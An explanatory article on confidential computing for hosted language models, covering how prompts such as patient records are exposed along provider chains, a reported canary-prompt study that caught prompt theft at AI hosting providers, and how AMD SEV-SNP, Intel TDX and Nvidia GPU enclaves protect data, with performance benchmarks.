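# Trusted computation for AI systems that handle sensitive data

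## What trusted computation means and why AI services need it

Trusted computation is computing on a machine that someone else controls, with evidence of which software runs there and technical limits on who can read or alter the data. The usual case is a rented server. Before sending data, the customer wants to know which program will receive it and whether the server's operators can read it. For AI services, the techniques are enclaves, attestation and auditable execution. An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement that identifies the enclave's software to a remote party. Auditable execution provides records and proofs that outsiders can use to check what ran. The industry sells attested enclaves as confidential computing.

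The problem is harder to avoid with AI than with older cloud services. A storage company can keep an encrypted file without having the key, but a language model ordinarily needs the prompt's unencrypted text, so whoever runs the model has access to that text too.

### A patient's record on its way to a model

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted language model, one that runs on another company's computers, to help write discharge letters. When a doctor requests a letter, the hospital's software puts the patient's record (diagnoses, medication, laboratory values) into a prompt and sends it to the model. The software encrypts the connection with TLS, the protocol that secures web browsing, so an eavesdropper on the network cannot read the record. But TLS protects the record only until it reaches the machine at the other end of the connection, which decrypts it. If that machine belongs to an intermediary,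 it holds the record in plaintext, or readable form, before encrypting it again and sending it on.

| Who or what handles the request | Why the record is readable there |
|---|---|
| Reseller | Sells access to another company's model; its servers decrypt each request to bill it and pass it on |
| Gateway | Chooses a provider for each request, ending one encrypted connection and opening another |
| Inference provider | Runs the model, which needs plaintext; its staff can switch on logging |
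| Cloud staff | Look after the servers that the inference provider rents, with maintenance tools and physical access |
| Operating system | Manages the memory of every program on the server, including the model's |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine among several customers and can read the memory of each |

For a hospital that buys directly from a large AI company, the top two rows don't apply, but the rest do. The bottom two rows are programs, which have no personal interest in the data, but anyone who gains control of them, whether an administrator or an intruder, can see the same data. Intruders also target gateways. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who exploited LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, and stole credentials.

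Engineers classify data protection by where the data is. Data at rest is on a disk, and disk encryption protects it from someone who steals the disk. Data in transit is on the network, where TLS protects it. Data in use is in the memory of a processor or a graphics chip (GPU) while a program computes on it, and on an ordinary server it is unencrypted. Almost everything in the table is a problem of protecting data in use.

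Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity means that they cannot change the data or the computation unnoticed. The hospital needs both, because a host that never looked at the record could still do harm by swapping the model for a cheaper one or altering a dose in the answer.

The hospital, which is the data owner here on the patient's behalf, is one of three parties with something to protect. The model owner has spent a great deal on the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and does not want the machine's operator or a customer to copy them. The operator has to protect its machines and its other customers from whatever code a tenant runs. These interests can conflict. For instance, a model owner that keeps its software secret makes it harder for the hospital to check what that software does with a record.

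### Two million bait prompts

For a long time, the rows in the table above would have been mostly hypothetical. In November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos provided evidence for several of them. *Three breaches, endless leaks*, by its chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reported the results of seeding two million AI prompts with canary tokens, which are bait secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

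KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web links and login details, including keys to accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys were real, but the accounts were empty and logged every action. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any attempt to use it showed that somebody had read that prompt, and Dragos could look up the model, route and privacy setting involved. Dragos also traced the routes by including the address of an image on its own server, so that any system that fetched the image revealed its network address. It sent slightly malformed requests as well, because each router wraps the next router's error message in its own, and the combined message shows the chain. Of about two thousand routes, several hundred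 included a system that Dragos could not identify, so a hospital whose request took one of those routes could not have told a patient who had held the record.

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the thieves took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys planted as bait. Some of those keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. None of the providers has publicly confirmed this, but if Dragos is right, the theft happened before any privacy setting could take effect. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*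 (2026), the thief tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for further secrets and tried to add its own users. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the providers were also handling real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

Some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

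Other leaks needed no attacker. On an open marketplace for inference, where requests go to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and collected the requests they received. One of them, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. At least one planted key had reached the marketplace through a router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The Hacker News reports that another seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) to every prompt. This is a failure of integrity, which a customer who worried only about secrecy would not have noticed.

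A Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so the marking gave no visible protection. Prompts sent to American companies hosting the lab's models triggered the same fetching. Dragos's post did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing a Reuters report, states that Dragos identified it as MiniMax.

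MiniMax published its explanation on 24 November. According to the summary in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from ZDR requests. MiniMax said it had since disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed, and deleted the addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opened links.

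That would account for most of the automatic fetching, but it explains one episode less well. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on it. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, the secret link in it turned up in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the link might have come from a stored log of web addresses, which an employee looking into the complaint could have searched for those eight characters. Either way, part of a prompt was still on file more than three weeks later, and people were sharing it.

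OpenRouter, a gateway that offers many providers' models through one interface, had been sending customers' requests to some of the companies involved. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it removed three providers, notified all customers who might be affected, and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is adapting the canary method for continuous use and will ask for validation before it restores an endpoint's eligibility. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached. Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold MiniMax's models, stopped the traffic and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to those models as exposed. OpenRouter's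 page also links to incident notices from Novita, Together and Phala. Phala runs models inside enclaves, as does NEAR AI, which had a breach of its own, so an enclave alone does not guarantee that data is safe.

The study gives no breach rate for the industry as a whole, and its count of breaches is probably a minimum, because a canary detects a breach only when someone uses the planted AWS keys. A thief who copied medical records and ignored the keys would have left no trace in Dragos's logs.

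The episode does show that zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual promise. It binds only the company that makes it, but a prompt may pass through several other companies, each able to see all of it. The promise covers storage after processing, so data is as exposed as before while it is in use. The customer also cannot check whether the provider keeps the promise without a test on the scale of planting two million canaries. Providers have reasons to keep logs, mainly to detect misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic have retention rules for that purpose. *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one attempt at a compromise.

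The hospital could run a model on its own premises. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this purpose costs $6,950, though the company thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work. Patient records may well be sensitive enough. But the hospital would then give up every model whose owner does not release the weights, and it would be responsible for securing the machine.

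### What it takes to check a promise

To replace the promise with something that the hospital can check, engineers use a few tools that are much older than language models.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 takes an input of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hospital that knows the hash of an approved program can therefore recognise any copy of it. The hash that identifies the software in an enclave is called a **measurement**.

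A **digital signature** shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer's computer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. It computes the signature from the message's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and changing a single bit of the message makes the check fail.

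The hospital still needs to know that the public key belongs to a genuine processor and not to a program on somebody's laptop. It can check this with a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed the certificate needs its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that the hospital's software has had from the start. Browsers use this kind of **certificate chain** every time they open a secure website. For enclaves, the root key normally belongs to the chip's manufacturer.

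A **threat model** states which attackers a system should withstand and what those attackers can do. For example, a design may stop an administrator who controls the operating system remotely but offer no protection against a technician who can open the server and attach wires to its memory. A provider that calls its service secure tells a hospital very little unless it also names the attackers the service should withstand.

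The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. With an ordinary hosted model, the claim that nobody outside the hospital reads the record depends on every row of the table and on the good conduct of the staff. An enclave is meant to shut out the host, which includes the machine's operator and the software that manages the machine. If it does, the claim depends on the processor, its built-in software and the programs inside the enclave. That list still involves a lot of engineering, but it is much shorter, and outsiders can examine some of it.

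In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure breaks the security guarantee, whether or not anyone has shown that it deserves to be relied on. In ordinary speech, calling something trusted implies that it does deserve this. The terms "trusted computation" and "trusted execution environment" (another name for an enclave) use the word in the engineering sense.

### Why hardware, when cryptography could do it

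The weak spot in this arrangement is the manufacturer, because everything else depends on its chips and root key. Cryptographers have two ways to compute on data without exposing it to any single outside machine, and neither requires a special chip.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Given E(a) and E(b), the encryptions of two numbers, the provider can compute an encryption of a + b or a × b without a key that can decrypt them. Additions and multiplications are enough to approximate everything a neural network does, so in principle the provider could run its model on the encrypted record and return an encrypted letter that only the hospital can open. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first scheme that supports arbitrary computations on encrypted data. The drawback is the extra memory and computation required. An encrypted number takes up far more space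 than a plain one. It also contains a small random error that grows with each operation, especially multiplication, so the computer has to run a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping to refresh the number before the error swamps the result. Some parts of a language model, such as those that need exponentials and division, can't be expressed exactly with additions and multiplications, so engineers have to replace them with polynomial approximations.

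Multi-party computation splits the data among several servers instead. Suppose the record contains the value 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The hospital sends a random number, 83, to one server and 22 to the other. Neither number alone reveals anything about the value, but they add up to 105, which wraps around to 5. To add two hidden values, each server adds its own shares. Multiplication takes more work. In one standard method, the servers hold shares of random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab, prepared in advance. To multiply hidden values x and y, they reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and then compute shares of xy = c + db + ea + de. Multiplying hidden values therefore requires messages between the servers, and a language model needs an enormous number of these multiplications. The data also stays private only if the servers'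 owners don't pool their shares, which would let them read everything. The three-server design in *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) needed about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a small model by present standards.

Cryptographic methods have become much faster since then, and one system reportedly generates about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a 300-token discharge letter takes 25 minutes, compared with 25 hours at PUMA's rate. An ordinary hosted model writes the same letter in seconds. This difference in speed is the main reason for using hardware. An enclave runs the model on plaintext with the processor's normal instructions, but the hospital has to accept the chip's manufacturer into its trusted computing base. If cryptographic methods became a few hundred times faster on large models, the case for using enclaves would look much weaker.

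In the early 2000s an industry group standardised the trusted platform module, a small chip on a computer's main board that records hashes of the software loaded at start-up and can sign a report of them. The report gives evidence of what software the machine loaded, but the chip does not hide a program's memory from the operating system. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015, hid that memory for a single process at a time. Early versions offered about 128 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a language model. AMD and later Intel extended the protection to whole virtual machines, so customers could move existing software into an enclave with few changes. Large models still could not run this way because they need GPUs, which were outside the protected area until Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, with a confidential mode that brings the GPU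 inside it.

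## How enclaves protect data in a processor's memory

An AI service that uses enclaves usually runs them as confidential virtual machines, which are protected as a whole from the host. The two main designs are AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), which has been in its EPYC server processors since 2021, and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), which arrived in 2023 with the fourth generation of its Xeon processors. In both designs, the host still starts the virtual machine, supplies its memory and decides when it runs. But a component that the host cannot control holds the encryption keys, and the hardware limits what the host can do with the memory.

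### From launch to shutdown

Suppose the hospital's inference provider starts a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. The processor chip contains a small separate microcontroller, the AMD Secure Processor, which runs AMD-signed firmware. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out the commands that the host sends to this firmware. In outline, a launch goes like this:

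1. The host gives up a page of memory (a page is normally a block of 4 kilobytes). The firmware stores the virtual machine's keys and settings there in encrypted form, and the host can no longer write to it.
2. The host chooses a numbered slot for the virtual machine, and the firmware installs a fresh random encryption key in that slot. The host must first clear the processor's caches, which hold plaintext. Otherwise the new virtual machine might read data left behind by the slot's previous occupant.
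3. The host supplies the starting software. The firmware loads it and hashes each page together with its address, which produces the measurement that a customer later checks through attestation.
4. The firmware finalises the measurement, and the host can run the virtual machine.

The customer can set a policy that stays fixed for the life of the virtual machine. For example, the policy can forbid debug mode, in which the host can use the firmware to decrypt memory.

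The starting software is not secret, because the host had it before the virtual machine started. The patient's record should arrive only after attestation, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. An engine in the memory controller uses the virtual machine's key to encrypt any part of the record that leaves the chip for main memory, and decrypts it when it returns. The record is plaintext inside the chip. When the host takes back a processor core, the hardware encrypts the contents of the virtual machine's registers (the core's working storage) before any host software runs.

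To end the virtual machine, the host sends the firmware a command to decommission it. The firmware blocks the slot and disables the page that held the settings. The memory chips may still contain the encrypted record, but the next customer's virtual machine has a different key.

A TDX launch is similar, except that the host sends its requests to Intel software running on the main processor cores.

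### AMD's table of page owners

AMD's first version of SEV, in 2017, encrypted memory and did little else. The host could not read the data but could still overwrite it. For example, it could save a page's ciphertext, wait for the virtual machine to change the page, and then put back the old ciphertext, which would still decrypt correctly. In a white paper, AMD (2020) described the earlier versions as designed for a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. Its basic rule is that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

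Enforcing this rule is hard because the host controls where everything is in memory. A virtual machine numbers its own pages, and the host keeps a table that translates each number (the guest address) into a place in the memory chips (the physical address). AMD leaves that table with the host and adds a second one, the reverse map table, which host software cannot write to directly. Each physical page has a 16-byte entry in the reverse map table, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*, Linux enables SEV-SNP only if the table covers all of the server's memory. A server with one terabyte of memory therefore needs a 4-gigabyte table, about 0.4% of the total.

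An entry records the page's owner, the guest address it belongs to and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. After the processor translates an address, it compares the result with the entry and blocks the access if they don't match. It makes this check for all writes and for the virtual machine's reads of its own private pages.

To add a page, the host assigns it with one special instruction, and the virtual machine then accepts it with another that only the virtual machine can use. The scheme works only if the virtual machine never accepts the same guest address twice. The simplest way to ensure this is to accept all memory at start-up and refuse any more afterwards. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the operating system inside the virtual machine.

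The table is in ordinary memory, and its own entries protect it. Those entries don't exist until the Secure Processor creates them, so it has to guard the table during set-up. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) showed that an attacker could exploit this phase to break SEV-SNP.

### Intel's trusted module

Intel TDX takes control of the translation table for private pages away from the host. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that an Intel-signed program called the TDX module builds, runs and removes the confidential virtual machines. The module runs in its own processor mode, from a range of memory that the processor prevents other software from accessing. Intel lists two tables associated with the module. A protected page table translates the guest addresses of private pages, and a second table tracks how every physical page is allocated. The host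 can ask the module to change an entry in either table but cannot change it directly.

Each virtual machine's key has a number, which is included in the upper bits of the memory address. The processor rejects these private numbers if software outside the module's mode uses them. Each 64-byte line of memory also has an ownership bit that shows whether the last write used a private key.

Intel (2026) describes an optional 28-bit integrity code for each line of memory, computed from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key. A random change to the line would go undetected about once in 270 million attempts. The code takes up space otherwise used for correcting memory errors, so an operator who turns it on gives up some reliability.

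### Three attacks on the patient's record

Suppose the record is in one page of the virtual machine's memory and the host has become hostile, perhaps because an intruder controls the hypervisor.

On the first SEV-SNP processors, a host that reads a protected page of memory gets ciphertext. The encryption is deterministic, so the same 16 bytes at the same address, under the same key, always give the same ciphertext. By reading the page repeatedly, the host can tell when a value changes and when it changes back. If a field has only a few possible values, such as a positive or negative test result, the host may be able to build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding. In a patch series on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025), AMD's Ashish Kalra explains that the host then reads a constant value instead of the ciphertext, and that customers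 can require the feature in their launch policy. Under TDX, the host also reads a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext.

**Replaying an old copy.** Suppose a doctor adds a penicillin allergy to the record, and the host tries to restore the earlier version so that the model won't see the allergy. On AMD, the write fails because the reverse map table lists the virtual machine as the page's owner. The processor raises a fault, and the new record stays in place. On Intel, the host has no old ciphertext to replay, since its reads returned only the fixed pattern. It can still destroy the record by overwriting the page, but this clears the ownership bits. When the virtual machine next reads the page, the hardware signals an error instead of returning the host's data.

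The only legitimate way for an AMD host to hold an old copy of a page is to move the page to disk when memory runs short. The firmware encrypts each page that leaves memory and stores its guest address and an authentication tag (a short code that depends on the contents) in a separate page that the host cannot write to. When the page returns, the firmware checks both the address and the tag, and it rejects an outdated copy.

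**Mapping the page to another address.** The host can also leave the record unchanged and alter the address translation, so that the record's guest address leads to a different physical page. On AMD processors, the host must first assign the new page to that guest address, and the hardware then marks the page as not yet accepted. The virtual machine's next access therefore causes an exception. Because the virtual machine had already accepted that address, it can treat the exception as a sign of an attack and shut down. If the host instead maps two guest addresses to one physical page, the processor blocks access through one of them because the page's entry lists only the other.

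On Intel processors, the host cannot edit the translation. It can request that the module remove the page and add a new one at the same address, but the virtual machine has to accept the new page before using it, and accepting it wipes the contents.

These defences protect against attacks by software. Intel does not list protection against replay attacks by someone with physical access to the memory, and AMD treats attacks on the memory bus of a running machine as out of scope.

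### What the host can still do

The host can refuse to run the virtual machine, or stop it while it is writing a discharge letter. Both companies leave this out of their threat models, and they probably have to, because a cloud company must be able to take back its own hardware. A hospital that depends on the service needs a second provider or a way to keep working when the service is unavailable.

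The host also runs the network and the disks. Ordinary devices cannot access private memory, so the virtual machine copies outgoing data into shared pages, which the host can read. Software inside the virtual machine has to encrypt the data before copying it, with TLS for the network and disk encryption for storage. The host can still see how much data moves, when, and where it goes. It can also replace an entire encrypted disk with an older copy. Neither SEV-SNP nor TDX would detect that, because their guarantees cover only memory.

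A virtual machine also relies on the host for some information about its surroundings. Cheng and colleagues list the clock, sources of randomness and descriptions of the hardware among the inputs that a hostile host can manipulate. In an example from AMD, a host that understates the size of a save area could lead the virtual machine to reserve too little memory, so that the processor later writes past the end of it. SEV-SNP can have the firmware check such values and can limit when the host may interrupt the virtual machine, but both protections are optional. The host can also see which pages the virtual machine uses, and Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists this side channel among the attacks that SEV-SNP does not stop.

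### Smaller enclaves, and enclaves that rely on the cloud

Because Intel's older SGX protects only one process, its trusted computing base is small, but the program inside cannot call the operating system directly to open a file or network connection. Developers have to split the program into protected and unprotected parts or wrap it in a compatibility layer. Early SGX processors also kept a tree of counters that could detect replay even by an attacker with access to the memory chips. The tree was one reason protected memory was so small, and Intel dropped it from later server processors to allow larger enclaves.

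Amazon's cloud service, AWS, launched Nitro Enclaves in 2020 on a different principle. A customer who rents a virtual machine sets aside some of its processor cores and memory for the enclave. AWS's Nitro hypervisor, working with hardware that AWS designed, prevents the rest of the rented machine from accessing the enclave. The enclave has no disk, network connection or way to log in, and it communicates only with the rented machine, over a local channel. If the hospital's inference provider rents from AWS, this can protect the record from the provider's staff. It gives much weaker assurance that the record is protected from AWS, because AWS builds and operates the isolation and signs the attestation.

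Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture is closer to TDX. According to Cheng and colleagues, it adds a "realm world" for confidential virtual machines and a "root world" for the firmware that oversees memory. A table records which world each page belongs to, and only the root-world firmware can change it. A small manager in the realm world keeps the virtual machines separate. Arm licenses its designs to other manufacturers, so the customer must also trust whoever made the chip and its firmware.

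| Design | What it protects | What must work outside the enclave | What must work inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One process | Intel's processor and its attestation software | The program and its libraries |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's processor and the Secure Processor's firmware | A full operating system and everything on it |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's processor, the TDX module and its loaders, and the SGX enclaves used for attestation | A full operating system and everything on it |
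| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Part of a rented machine | AWS's hypervisor, hardware and operating practices | A small operating system and the program |
| Arm's design | A virtual machine | The chip, the root-world firmware and the realm manager | A full operating system and everything on it |

Intel publishes the TDX module's source code, which helps outsiders look for flaws. But Cheng and colleagues point out that customers must still trust that the version Intel signed matches the published code.

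### Why AI services protect the whole machine

The software that serves a language model includes drivers, numerical libraries and a web server, most of it written without enclaves in mind. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, attribute SGX's slow adoption to complicated development, limited compatibility and reduced speed. A confidential virtual machine avoids most of these problems by running the operating system inside the protected environment too. The article *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that on third-generation EPYC processors SEV-SNP reduced performance by about 4% on a general processor benchmark and 2% on server-side Java. Those are processor workloads, and programs that move a lot of data through shared pages can slow down more. A simpler reason to use a confidential virtual machine for large models is that Nvidia's GPU protection works only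 together with one, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.

The drawback is a larger trusted computing base. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine uses only part of it, but a serious flaw in that part could expose the record from inside the enclave. An ordinary management tool could also expose it. Schambach and colleagues describe how an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read the data there with full privileges. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the hardware treats the administrator's commands as the virtual machine's own.

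To fix this, they bring back some of SGX's approach. A module in the virtual machine's kernel measures the AI application, a separate service releases decryption keys only to an application that passes, and the kernel blocks memory dumps. The administrator can still access the virtual machine but should not be able to obtain the keys. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they measured no slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine.

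AMD offers another way to divide the inside of the enclave, using four privilege levels. A small security service can run at the highest level, out of reach of the main operating system. Microsoft's Azure cloud uses these levels for a paravisor, a layer that handles SEV-SNP for operating systems that have almost no support for it. This makes existing software much easier to move into an enclave, but it also puts a Microsoft program inside the enclave, which the customer has to trust.

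## Extending the enclave to GPUs, and what it costs in speed

A confidential virtual machine protects the patient's record in the processor's memory, but a large language model does nearly all of its work on a GPU, a separate device with its own memory. The GPU connects to the processor over PCIe, the standard link for add-on devices. With an ordinary GPU, the host can use this link to change the GPU's settings and read its memory, including any patient record the virtual machine sends there. A technician can also attach a bus analyser, a common engineering tool, and record everything that crosses the link.

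Nvidia's solution is to turn the GPU into an enclave as well, and to encrypt the traffic between the two.

### How a prompt reaches the GPU

When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver and a microcontroller on the GPU agree on a master key. Gu and colleagues explain that the driver and microcontroller then derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Before sending any data, the virtual machine should check signed evidence that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode.

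Like any other device, the GPU has to exchange data with the virtual machine through shared memory. The staging area there is called a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the mechanism. For the hospital's prompt, it works like this:

1. The hospital's TLS connection ends inside the virtual machine. The software there decrypts the record and converts it into tokens, which are now just a list of numbers.
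2. The GPU driver encrypts the list with AES-GCM, a cipher that also produces an authentication tag, and puts the ciphertext in the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU reads the bounce buffer over the PCIe link. The host can read it too, but sees only ciphertext.
4. The GPU checks the tag, decrypts the tokens and stores them in a protected region of its own memory.
5. The GPU runs the model on the plaintext and produces the next token of the discharge letter.
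6. The GPU encrypts that token and returns it through a bounce buffer. The driver decrypts it in private memory.

The last two steps repeat for every token of the letter. The virtual machine then sends the letter to the hospital over TLS. The commands that start each piece of work on the GPU are also encrypted in transit.

Each message's encryption depends on a counter that both ends keep. If the host resends an old message, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has moved on and the tag no longer matches. The software has to replace the key before the counter runs out. According to release notes from Nvidia (2025), one Hopper mode could not replace keys while running, so operators had to restart the virtual machine to get new ones.

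### What Nvidia protects in each generation

Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) store data in their memory as plaintext. Gu and colleagues found that they use access control to protect it. The GPU can set aside about 90% of its memory as a protected region and block direct access to it from outside. The host can reach only a small subset of the GPU's control registers. Nvidia reasons that the memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which the threat model excludes as impractical. The host can still reassign the GPU from one customer to another, so the GPU has to wipe its memory in between.

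| Hardware | GPUs in one enclave | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 and H200 | One, or all eight in a server | Encrypted | Plaintext | Plaintext behind access control |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to eight | Encrypted | Encrypted | Apparently plaintext behind access control |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 | One | Encrypted | Not applicable | Encrypted |
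| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Unclear |

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper's multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to a single virtual machine. This keeps other customers off that hardware, but the GPUs don't encrypt the traffic between them, so someone who managed to tap the NVLink wiring could read parts of the computation.

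Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink, but Nvidia's release notes from August 2025 still allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine. A user later reported in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight were working with a newer driver.

It is harder to establish whether a B200 encrypts its memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but they assumed the security properties without testing them. Nvidia's release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory is outside the GPU package. A hospital should probably assume that a B200 works like an H100 in this respect.

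Google Cloud offers the RTX PRO 6000 in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. Google's description refers to AMD SEV, so a hospital should ask whether this means SEV-SNP, the version that Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the enclave to a whole rack, which matters because providers increasingly spread their largest models over one. Blackwell racks pair their GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, which has no confidential computing, so Blackwell enclaves need an Intel or AMD processor instead. Nvidia's technical description of the Rubin platform lists confidential computing as a feature of Vera, Grace's successor. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 36 Vera processors and 72 Rubin GPUs, and Nvidia says the rack encrypts the PCIe links, the NVLink connections and the direct links between processors and GPUs. Nvidia now describes the rack as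 in full production and promises "near-native performance", but the independent benchmarks below cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

### Attaching the GPU directly

The bounce buffer is slow because the processor has to encrypt everything in software and make an extra copy of it. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time did this work for each GPU. Using more threads didn't help, and with 16 threads the transfer rate into the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

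Direct device attachment removes the extra copy. The PCIe standard for it is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Before the virtual machine accepts a device, it checks the device's certificates and measurements, and the device's configuration is locked. The device can then read and write private memory itself, while hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. An accepted GPU has much more access than one limited to a bounce buffer, so the check matters more.

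Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both need support from the processor, GPU, firmware and operating systems, and any PCIe switch on the route must pass the encrypted traffic. Intel built TDX Connect into its Xeon 6 processors and announced in 2025 that Nvidia planned to support this kind of attachment on Blackwell.

The software has taken longer. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a set of changes to Linux from December 2025, provided link encryption but left the rest of TDISP for later. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy was still submitting the code that lets a virtual machine on an AMD processor accept a device (*PCI/TSM*). Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. Microsoft has demonstrated TDISP at up to 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s), but with Azure Boost networking, not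 a GPU.

### Speed with protection on and off

Two benchmark studies from 2026 compared protected and unprotected inference on the same kind of hardware, both with Intel TDX.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200s and ran each test twice, changing only whether the protection was on. They work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of Nvidia, but they presumably have an interest in making the slowdown look acceptable.

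| Hardware | Model and load | Tokens per second, unprotected | Tokens per second, protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 new requests per second | 1,459 | 1,239 | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 new requests per second | 994 | 820 | 17.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Four B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
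| Eight B200s, adapted software | The same model and load | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| Eight B200s, adapted software | The same, with 256-token answers | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |

The table gives every loss as a percentage of the unprotected speed. Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% for the H100 because they divide by the protected speed, which gives a larger percentage for the same gap. A second run of the eight-GPU test with long answers gave a loss of 2.8%, so the loss in that test is about 3%.

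On the H100, protection raised the average time to the first token by 22% for Mistral, from 280 to 341 seconds, and by 28% for Qwen, from 395 to 504 seconds. The waits were this long because the test sent requests much faster than the GPU could handle them. Mistral received ten per second, but the same setup completed only about 1.5 per second in another test. Most of the measured delay is therefore time spent in a queue, which grows faster when the GPU is slower, so the results do not mean that protection adds a minute to an ordinary request.

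When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, protection raised Mistral's median response time by 12% to 16%. Qwen's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests with protection on, compared with about 40 with it off. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. A provider that planned its capacity from tests on a lightly loaded server could therefore have too little, and the researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% more as a starting point.

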